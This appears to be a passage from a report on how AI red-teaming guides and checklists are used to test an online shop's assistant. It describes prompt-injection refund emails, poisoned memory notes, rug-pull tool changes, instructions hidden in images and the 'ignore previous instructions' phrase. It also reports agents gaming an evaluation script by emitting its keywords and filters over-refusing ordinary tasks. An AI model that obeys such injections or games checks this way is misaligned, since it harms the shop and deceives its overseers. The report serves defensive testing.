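Only seven of the 12 rows contain a test. Eleven have an entry in at least one column, so counting labels would misleadingly suggest that the guides cover 92% of the shop's risks. Even where a test exists, the generic version may miss the shop's problem. For example, every column in the refund tool's row has an entry, but a team could run APP-06 and follow the Cloud Security Alliance's steps without ever asking the payment software to refund an unreturned order.

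Matching can go wrong in other ways. *Red Team Frameworks and Plugins*, an undated post on DEV Community, matches risks to plugins in Promptfoo, where a plugin is a set of automated attacks of one kind. It lists the "excessive-agency" plugin beside four of the ten LLM risks, including denial of service and supply chain flaws. For the supply chain, the evidence is that the application made unauthorised commitments or tried to call third parties, which doesn't show whether somebody tampered with a plugin the shop installed. For poisoned training data, the evidence is invented facts, which a model with clean training data also produces.

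A language model that does the matching is likely to make subtler mistakes. In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Voicu (2026) had a model sort 20 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix into the categories of FAIR-CAM, which classifies controls by what they do to reduce risk. She measured the model's agreement with a human expert using kappa, which corrects for chance matches and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. The model scored 0.847, which looks excellent.

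Other checks went worse. The model agreed with existing published crosswalks on 7 of 11 controls. Rewording a control without changing its meaning changed the answer about one time in five. Voicu also wrote eight pairs of controls that used nearly the same words but did different jobs, such as assessing a threat and resisting it, and the model told only three pairs apart. These samples are small (7 of 11 fits a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 85%), and there was only one human expert, so Voicu's conclusion that the mappings are trustworthy in aggregate is a weak basis for a compliance decision. The failure on similar pairs is the useful finding, because a few words can change what a control does. For example, "The software alerts staff to refunds for unreturned orders" does not stop the payment, but "The software blocks refunds for unreturned orders" does.

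### Filling the gaps

The blank row is the easiest to fill, because the ASVS and the Web Security Testing Guide cover ordinary web flaws.

**Interactions between agents.** *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) found that the OWASP guide only partly covers several dangers that arise between agents, such as hidden message channels, and proposed new categories. In one example, a chain of agents returns the keywords that an evaluation script looks for without doing the task. If the shop's test marked a run as safe whenever the returns agent wrote "refund rejected", two agents could pass it while money left the account, so the payment record is better evidence.

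The Cloud Security Alliance's guide tells testers to plant a false note in persistent memory, but the shop has to decide what counts as a failure. A sensible rule is that one customer's note must never reach another customer's conversation. The tester can check this in the log of what the model received. Asking for the returns deadline in 20 new conversations is a weaker test, because 20 correct answers are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

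**MCP servers.** *MCP-38* includes the "rug pull", where a tool changes its behaviour after the owner approves it. This threat falls under several of OWASP's agentic categories but matches none of them exactly, so a tester working through that list could easily skip it. To test for this, the shop can change the description of a harmless tool on its test server after approval, keep the name and version the same, and see whether the application detects the change.

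**Images.** IMDA leaves multimodal applications out of the Starter Kit, and the AISVS entry in the table gives only the general rule that the application should screen outside input. OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Manual does cover instructions hidden in images. A tester who sends a photo with a refund instruction on it should also check the filter's log, because a filter that reads only typed text will have nothing to screen.

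A cost limit on each conversation doesn't stop an attacker who opens many. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same attack with agents, where ten agents each call an expensive tool ten times, which is harder to spot than one agent calling it 100 times. The shop's plan rules out flooding the model, but the tester can set very low limits on the staging copy, keep 20 conversations just under them, and check whether anything stops the total cost from growing.

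**Model updates.** Three of the four documents have no test for model updates, and the Starter Kit only suggests comparing with the previous version. The shop should keep its 20 refund emails and send each one ten times, along with a few new ones, whenever the AI developer announces a new version and on a fixed schedule in between. The work grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents make ten pairs, and an update to one agent affects four of those pairs.

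### Version drift

A crosswalk can go out of date within a year of publication because the documents it maps keep changing. The DEV Community post still uses old numbers for the LLM Top 10. Eight of its ten labels match OWASP's first edition, from 2023, and the other two don't match the entries with the same numbers in either later edition.

| Number | In the post | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
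| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |

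A shop that used the post with the 2026 list would run privacy attacks for LLM06 and believe that it had tested for runaway bills. Even with the numbers corrected, the shop would not test whether its page runs code from a reply, because the post has no entry for output handling. The post's agentic labels don't match OWASP's either. Its A01 is "Excessive Autonomy", whereas OWASP's first agentic entry is agent goal hijack.

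Official crosswalks also go out of date. PkgStats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* reproduces the description of an earlier release of OWASP's crosswalk, which used the 2025 LLM list, the agentic Top 10 from December 2025 and version 4.0.3 of the ASVS. OWASP was therefore still using the old ASVS more than six months after version 5.0.0 came out. NIST runs a programme that collects mappings in one place, but according to Crosswalker's *OLIR*, it doesn't automatically flag a mapping when one of the two documents changes.

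The shop's coverage table is small enough for one person to keep current:

1. Write the edition into every entry, for example "LLM03:2026 Excessive agency" or "v1.0-C9.4.3". Include the name as well as the number, so that a mismatch is easy to see.
2. Record the relationship (equivalent, subset, superset or intersects), a one-sentence reason, and the date of the decision.
3. Check each publisher's release page every three months and before each test. Move to a new version of ATLAS only at these checks.
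4. When a new edition appears, mark every row that cites the old one as unchecked. Read the new text before changing the number. OWASP's "system prompt leakage" became "hidden context exposure" in 2026, and a test that only asks for the system prompt may no longer cover the entry.
5. Have a second person match a sample of the rows without seeing the first person's answers. Where the two disagree, the entry probably needs a narrower relationship or a better reason.
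6. Add a row whenever the shop gives the assistant a new tool, data source or kind of input. No publisher will announce that change.
7. Keep the old table with the reports that used it, so that readers can look up what its numbers meant.

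## How testers use the guides in real engagements

Paid testers may use the guides differently from what a coverage table suggests, or not at all. The evidence suggests that testers decide what to attack based on the application, the client's wishes and their own experience, then pick individual tests from published lists. This conclusion is tentative, because researchers have interviewed few people who test products like the shop assistant, and much of the other evidence comes from firms that sell testing.

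### The interview studies

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews partly because companies often red-team in confidential settings that outsiders can't observe. Most clients' reports are also confidential. Published case studies, such as those from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, describe what a firm tested, but their writers choose what to include.

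Two other interview studies cover different groups. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with people in China who test generative AI, mostly for harmful content. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with practitioners and people who took part in red teaming events, and on observation of three public events.

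| Study | Interviews | Who they were | Why the results may not apply to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 17 | Company staff, contractors and university researchers | More than half had under a year's experience |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 | People who make or reuse sets of attack prompts, including 15 PhD students | Only three came from industry, and the researchers left out work on security exploits |
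| Singh and colleagues | 26 | Practitioners and event participants | Several of the quoted interviews date from 2023, before OWASP's testing guides existed |

None of the three studies was designed to count how often testers consult a published guide, so the best evidence is what the interviewees said about how they choose their tests.

### Who decides what to test

Ren and colleagues found that testers in industry got their ideas from developers' hints, talks with clients, aggressive users and managers' checklists. Some followed a list closely. On one social media company's team, four people divided a list of keywords and checked whether the company's comment-writing bot used them, and their discussions didn't go beyond the assigned words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor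 the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them.

These testers followed a list almost step by step, but the list came from a manager or a regulator. For example, a shop that gave its tester a list of banned words would learn whether its assistant was polite, but not how the assistant handled refunds.

Clients and managers also limit what testers can do. Eleven interviewees said red teaming started after the software was finished, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes. One tester said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defending team should win. Another said leaders ordered his team to stop after the team paused the sensors feeding a weather prediction system. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry,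 so that regulators would look at somebody else. Such a company could cite a guide in its report without caring much what the test found.

Published lists can also lose value once defenders have read them. Ren and colleagues describe defending teams that strengthen a system against the listed attacks beforehand, which leads managers to ask for new attacks. The manager of the expert with the sensitive terms told testers to avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed those. That is a bad assumption for prompt injection, which developers can't fully fix.

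Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 researchers who build attack sets. Ten reused existing sets, at least one of them to make results comparable with earlier papers. They usually accepted the sets' categories of harm too. One participant found that many of the 100-plus harmful actions in BeaverTails, a public set, were rewordings of each other. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench set because he disagreed with their labels. Nineteen of the 22 studied single-message attacks, so their sets would miss any refund trick that needs a conversation.

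Commercial testers have less need to match earlier papers, but they may still use the same datasets because those are free. One participant instead asked what the application was for, such as serving an insurance company or handling customer service, before choosing any data, which is closer to what a commercial tester needs.

The limited evidence about conventional penetration testers points the same way. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) notes that few studies have examined how these testers work. In the interviews it cites, testers recognised insecure settings they had seen on earlier jobs, guessed what else would be wrong, and chose attacks accordingly. For example, one outdated login setting might lead them to assume the whole network is ten years behind and to try attacks from that period.

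Some testing firms describe their work in similar terms. The German firm usd, in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), says that it relies on threat models and scenarios instead of "mere checklists". Stephens, in HackerOne's *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, says that red teamers look for ways to cause real impact by exploiting how a system is built and connected. Both texts advertise the skill of human testers, so they are weak evidence of what testers do on an ordinary job.

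Surveys add little evidence of how testers use the guides. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes a survey in which seven members of one small firm's development team judged three threat modelling methods. The researchers showed the team how well each method covered the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, using the risk list to compare other methods. Seven developers at one firm are too few to show how common this use is among testers.

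Many testers may also find the guides hard to use. According to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), companies increasingly share red teaming among policy analysts, subject experts and product managers, who may not know the vocabulary of attack prompts. Red teaming also has to fit around other work before a release, and a product manager with one free afternoon is unlikely to read a guide with more than 200 checklist items.

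### Ten working days at the shop

The schedule below is hypothetical. It uses the four steps that Ren and colleagues found in their interviews: guess the risks, design the tests, attack, and propose fixes. Like usd, the tester starts from a threat model. The firm sells ten days in total, so planning and reporting leave less time for attacks than in the shop's own plan.

| When | What the tester does | Which guide he uses, and why |
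|---|---|---|
| Before day 1: proposal | Describes the work and quotes a price | Names the OWASP documents he will draw on |
| Day 1: scoping | Draws every input and tool with the developers and the payments team | The OWASP AI Exchange, to agree which kinds of testing the price includes |
| Day 2: test selection | Writes attack scenarios, then a test plan | OWASP's AI Testing Guide, to find matching tests and spot anything he has missed |
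| Days 3–7: attacks | Attacks by chat, email, attachment and photo, and tests the payment software directly | Mostly none, though he may look up a procedure |
| Day 8: checking | Repeats each success and reads the doubtful replies himself | None |
| Day 9: report | Writes up the findings, fixes and untested parts | OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, for labels |
| Day 10: retest, after two weeks of repairs | Resends the saved attacks and some new ones | His first report, to keep the same labels |

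The interviews support the order of the steps. The choice of guide for each day is a guess based on what each document is good for.

**Scoping.** The OWASP AI Exchange divides the security testing of an AI system into three parts: conventional security testing, tests of whether the model resists attacks, and model performance validation. Performance validation checks the model against a fixed set of inputs and expected outputs, which can reveal that somebody has poisoned it. The shop's developers can run those checks whenever the model changes, so the testers spend the ten days on the other two parts.

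The tester also agrees on his tools on the first day, because they limit which tests are possible. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to choosing tools for testing a bank. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors but would look suspicious on someone trying to talk his way past the staff. At the shop, a tester whose software only sends chat messages could not try the refund email.

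The tester first asks the payments team how people have cheated the shop before, and writes his scenarios from the answers. He then opens the AI Testing Guide, finds that the refund email matches AITG-APP-02, and adds that identifier to his plan. He had been thinking only about refunds, but reading the other titles leads him to the test for unsafe output (APP-05), so he adds a scenario in which the shop's page runs code from a reply.

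The tester doesn't run the whole guide, because five eight-hour days would leave only 75 minutes for each of its 32 tests, including those that don't apply to a rented model. On day 4, his seventh test email gets the assistant to write a refund request. He spends most of day 5 finding out how often the email works, which wording matters and whether the payment software always rejects the request. He wouldn't have had time for this if he had been working through the guide in order.

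**Report mapping.** On day 9 he labels the email 7 finding with AITG-APP-02, LLM01:2026 Prompt injection, LLM03:2026 Excessive agency, and AML.T0053 from ATLAS version 2026.07. This takes a few minutes, and he could have added the same labels to a test he designed without any guide, so a reader can't tell from them whether the guides influenced the work. The test plan from day 2 is better evidence because any identifiers in it predate his findings.

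In the retest, the tester works mainly from his saved emails, logs and success rates. He labels any new attacks using the same editions of the guides as in the first report, so that the shop can compare the two reports.

### What OWASP tells buyers to ask

OWASP (2026) published its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* on 4 February to help buyers tell serious testing from "jailbreak-only" offers. The criteria cover both firms and automated tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), many buyers can't tell whether a firm can test how a real system behaves or will only run a packaged set of prompts.

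Help Net Security lists the warning signs. The table turns four of them into questions for the shop, with invented examples of better answers.

| Question for the firm | Warning sign | A better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where do your attacks come from? | A stock collection of jailbreaks, presented as original work | "We start from known ones, then write emails that imitate your returns department" |
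| How much will you cover? | One-click testing, or complete coverage | "Chat, email and the refund tool. We won't test the model's training data" |
| What do you look at to see if an attack worked? | Only the model's replies | "The tool log and the payment records" |
| How do you calculate your score? | A number without an explanation of severity or how to reproduce it | "Successes and attempts for each email, with the logs" |

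OWASP also tells buyers to look for attacks that run over several turns, original findings, reports that explain the business damage, and a person who verifies every serious result. Firms should isolate destructive tool calls, keep logs that let someone replay an attack step by step, and be able to test systems that keep information between sessions. The shop still needs the success rate, because a replayed log shows only one run.

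OWASP asks questions about data that are easy to overlook: how long the firm keeps prompts and replies, who can read them, and whether another company's model receives them. The last question matters at the shop because many testing tools use a model to grade replies. If a test reply contains a real customer's address, the grader's developer receives it too.

OWASP divides products into simple systems, such as chatbots and search over help documents, and advanced ones, which can act through tools. For simple systems, it suggests measuring how often jailbreaks succeed and how serious any leaks are, among other things. Its measures for advanced systems include the rate of unsafe tool calls. The shop assistant looks like a customer service chatbot, so a hurried buyer might choose the measures for simple systems and never ask about refunds.

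usd criticises this division as too broad, since even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also thinks that OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and ignores the web pages, apps and servers around the AI. The shop's own case supports the first and third complaints. The second suits a firm that sells human testers, though Ren and colleagues offer some support for it: 11 of 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated red teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones available. They mostly judged harmful content, where software struggles more than it does with a log of refund requests.

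Neither OWASP's summary nor Help Net Security's account gives evidence that buyers who use the criteria get better tests. Firms can also read the document and prepare the right answers. The shop could instead plant a weakness in the staging copy, such as a help page that only staff should see, and ask its two preferred firms for a paid half-day trial. A good firm may miss one planted flaw, but the shop would also see whether each firm asks about the refund tool, what it logs, and whether it tries anything that isn't in a public list.

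## Whether following a checklist shows that an application is secure

A completed checklist shows that someone ran specific tests on a particular day. Researchers disagree about how much more it shows. Critics say that fixed tests miss attackers who adapt, that teams fix only the problems on the list, that almost any exercise can count as red teaming, and that companies write reports mainly to reassure people. Even Bullwinkel and colleagues, who test Microsoft's products, acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current exercises work.

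### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had let through almost no attacks in their developers' own tests. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose and tuned an attack method for each defence and used a lot of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In an online contest, over 500 participants also found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another.

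These attackers had more money than someone trying to steal a pair of shoes, and in some tests they could see inside the model. The attacker in Ma, Li and colleagues' *AutoDojo* (2026) is closer to a fraudster who emails the shop. A language model writes an injection, is told only whether it worked, generates a possible explanation, and writes another, for six rounds. *AutoDojo* tests this attacker against ten defences and compares the results with those of AgentDojo's fixed built-in attack. The table gives some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, with one from Nasr's team for comparison.

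| Source | Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defences that only reword the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard, a filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | DataFilter, a filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | ProtectAI, a filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | DRIFT, which limits what the agent may do | 2.6% | 6.4% |

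The gap depends on the model, and GPT-4o-mini is small and old. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of attacks on PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. The gap also depends on which cases researchers choose. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% on adaptive ones, but the fixed test had 420 cases and the adaptive one used 40 that were already known to be vulnerable. Still, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones in all these results, and in CAISI's hijacking tests.

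A low rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for the fixed attack only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter placed in front of it would have looked effective. The tester's software can lower the rate too. In *MetaPI* (2026), a GPT model used as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time, partly because it refused to write some of the attacks. A supplier that reports a low rate should therefore say how often the same attacks succeeded with the defence switched off, and how many attacks its tool actually sent.

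The criticism applies to fixed sets of attacks more than to checklists in general. The Japanese institute's guide has testers revise their emails after each response, and a checklist can require a minimum number of rounds. But the results then depend on the tester's skill, so two firms' figures are harder to compare. Ma's team partly avoids this problem by fixing the procedure for inventing attacks instead of the attacks.

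Three defences that restrict the agent's actions (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE) kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of task, under both fixed and adaptive attacks. Members of the same team built ROPE, so somebody else should check that result. For the shop, a checklist item such as "the assistant can't use the refund tool while it reads a stranger's email" will stay useful longer than "the assistant resisted these 20 emails".

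### Repairing only what is on the list

Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, most of them at IBM, warned about this early in *Attack Atlas* (2024), drawing on experience rather than an experiment. They pointed out that many public attack sets target particular models, so passing one can give "a false sense of security" about a different model. Many attacks in one collection begin with words like "ignore previous instructions", and a filter trained on them may learn little except the phrase. At the shop, that filter might block a customer's message that says "Please ignore my previous email, the parcel has arrived", and let through a polite note written as if it came from the returns department.

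PIGuard and ProtectAI were over-cautious in Ma's tests. On every model, they cut the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. IMDA's kit also measures over-caution.

A checklist can also make a test too easy through the ordinary user request it pairs with each attack. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard let through 17.3% of adaptive attacks when the user had specified the task, but 54.2% when the action depended on what the agent read. "Summarise the email about order 1042" is therefore an easier test than "Deal with this morning's emails". If the shop's staff give the assistant vague requests, its tester should use vague requests too.

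Rawat's team also has a good reply to the complaint. Nobody can cover every attack, and real attackers mostly use simple ones that take little effort, so it makes sense to start with attacks that are likely and would do serious damage. Public lists are full of simple attacks, so an organization that has stopped them has stopped many would-be attackers, though not the patient ones.

The paper's taxonomy is partly out of date because it covers attacks made in a single message, while later guides have tests for tools, saved memory and agents that work together. Its advice to define success for each application is less dated. For example, many benchmarks count it as a failure when a model answers a request for malware with useless code, even though that code harms nobody.

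### A name for almost any exercise

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether red teaming was "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They studied six public exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude, 104 research papers, and comments that companies and other groups had sent to NIST. They found no agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to report. Recruits from crowdwork sites and public events, who had 30 to 50 minutes for each task, tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce. Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and fewer than a fifth dealt only with clear-cut ones, such as leaks of private data.

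That complaint was fair at the time. The guides have since resolved part of it, because a buyer can now name a document and a version. But two teams that follow the same document may still give their testers different instructions.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the framing of instructions affects red-teaming results. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, then had a model rewrite each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model followed each version against five target models, producing 20,812 usable results.

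Instructions that included worked examples led to successful attacks 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for instructions without them. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). The kind of harm tested mattered nearly as much as the target model. A typical change in the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of model changed them by about 1.31.

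The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the rest, because each came with particular original texts that also differed in other ways. A single model graded all the answers, and the harms included psychological and physical ones but not fraud. The main conclusion, that a test can't rule out a harm missing from its instructions, still matters to the shop.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that teams start red teaming too late and focus too narrowly on the model. They want people to challenge a product at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the shop, someone would ask before coding began whether an assistant that answers questions needs to issue refunds. They offer no data, and they acknowledge that methods from conventional security may not transfer to AI. OWASP and the Japanese institute already tell testers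 to examine the whole application, so the criticism applies more to teams that skip those parts than to the guides.

### Reports that reassure

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes red teaming as a way to calm the public, governments and investors, and notes that companies often advertise it when they launch a product. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that exercises tend to cover risks that are easy to measure, match a regulation or have caused a public scandal.

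All six exercises in the 2024 study found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Examples of the harmful output were published for only three. Readers often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the problems, which led Feffer and colleagues to warn that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process". They added that a company's own team has reasons not to recommend stopping a launch, while outsiders who might recommend it usually can't enforce it. Majumdar's team likewise calls red teaming "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the problems it finds, fixes them and checks the fixes.

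The evidence is limited because companies may do more in private than they publish, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. In all six cases, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which counts against calling it theatre. Some developers, such as Anthropic, now publish more detail, but the buyer of a test like the shop's has to ask for that detail.

### What a checklist is good for

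A checklist helps testers remember what to test. The recruits who kept returning to easy harms would have benefited from one because they would have had a next subject to move on to, and new testers benefit for the same reason. A checklist also gives buyers something specific to ask for. For example, a shop owner who knows nothing about prompt injection can still request the results of AITG-APP-02.

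A shared checklist can also make results comparable, but giving two tests the same label isn't enough. Reports on AI systems often compare attack success rates that measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to judging two drugs by comparing two-year survival under one with three-year survival under the other. Two rates are comparable if both tests use the same definition of success, the same range of attacker goals and the same conditions, and if the grading is accurate. A checklist could specify all of these except the accuracy of the grading, but an item as vague as "Test for prompt injection" specifies none of them.

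It's hard to show that following a checklist makes an application safer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that methods for testing compliance with AI security standards are underdeveloped. It asks researchers to find out whether assessments identify real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors agree, whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents, and whether bad assessments create a false sense of security.

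OWASP's long experience with websites doesn't by itself show whether an application that follows a checklist is secure. Its web Top 10 would have ten entries however safe websites became, so the ranking can't show improvement. Finding that firms using a standard suffer fewer break-ins wouldn't be enough either, because careful firms are more likely to adopt one. A better study would follow similar firms before and after some of them were required to adopt a standard.

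### What laws ask for

In October 2023 a US executive order directed federal agencies to develop guidelines for red teaming, which it defined broadly as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. In comments to NIST, even companies experienced in red teaming asked for something more concrete. The government has since rescinded the order. *AI Security Priorities* reports that US federal agencies have begun to develop purchasing rules tied to security assessments.

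The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name any. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, also cover resistance to attack. A shop's support assistant probably falls into neither group, so customers and partners who want test evidence would have to require it in a contract that specifies the tests.

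### Telling a real report from a formal one

Feffer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that every report should state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the owner did about the findings, and what other evaluations the system had gone through. Reports should also state what access testers had, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws.

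Here are two invented extracts from reports on the shop assistant.

**Extract A.** "We assessed the assistant against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications with an industry-leading platform. It blocked 99.2% of 5,000 attacks. The client has resolved all high-risk findings. We consider the assistant secure and ready for launch."

**Extract B.** "Two testers spent 16 working days on the staging copy between 31 August and 11 September, with access to the system prompt and logs. The shop had decided beforehand that any payment for an unreturned order would postpone the launch. We sent 20 emails ten times each. Email 7 led to four refund requests, and the payment software rejected all four. The shop then removed the refund tool from email handling. On 28 September we sent email 7 and six new emails ten times each and saw no refund requests. We didn't test emails in languages other than English."

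| What to look for | Extract A | Extract B |
|---|---|---|
| The system and the testers' access | "The assistant", with no version or date | Staging copy, dates, prompt and logs, but no model version |
| What counted as a success | Not stated | A refund request or a payment, counted separately |
| Attempts and successes for each attack | One average | Given for email 7, with the total for the rest |
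| Attacks that changed after failing | Not stated | Not stated |
| A result that would have delayed the launch | None | Any payment |
| Repairs and a retest | "Resolved", with no detail | The change, the date and new emails |
| Parts left out | None listed | Other languages |
| Time spent | Not stated | 16 working days |

Extract B is much better, but the shop should still ask which model version was tested and whether the testers rewrote the 19 emails that failed or only repeated them. If they only repeated them, the test was close to a fixed one.

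The 0.8% of 5,000 in Extract A is 40 successful attacks, and the extract doesn't describe what any of them did. They could all have produced rude replies, or one could have triggered a refund. Extract A still sounds more reassuring, partly because it has a bigger number. The firm may have done better work than its summary suggests, and the shop can find out by asking for those 40 logs.
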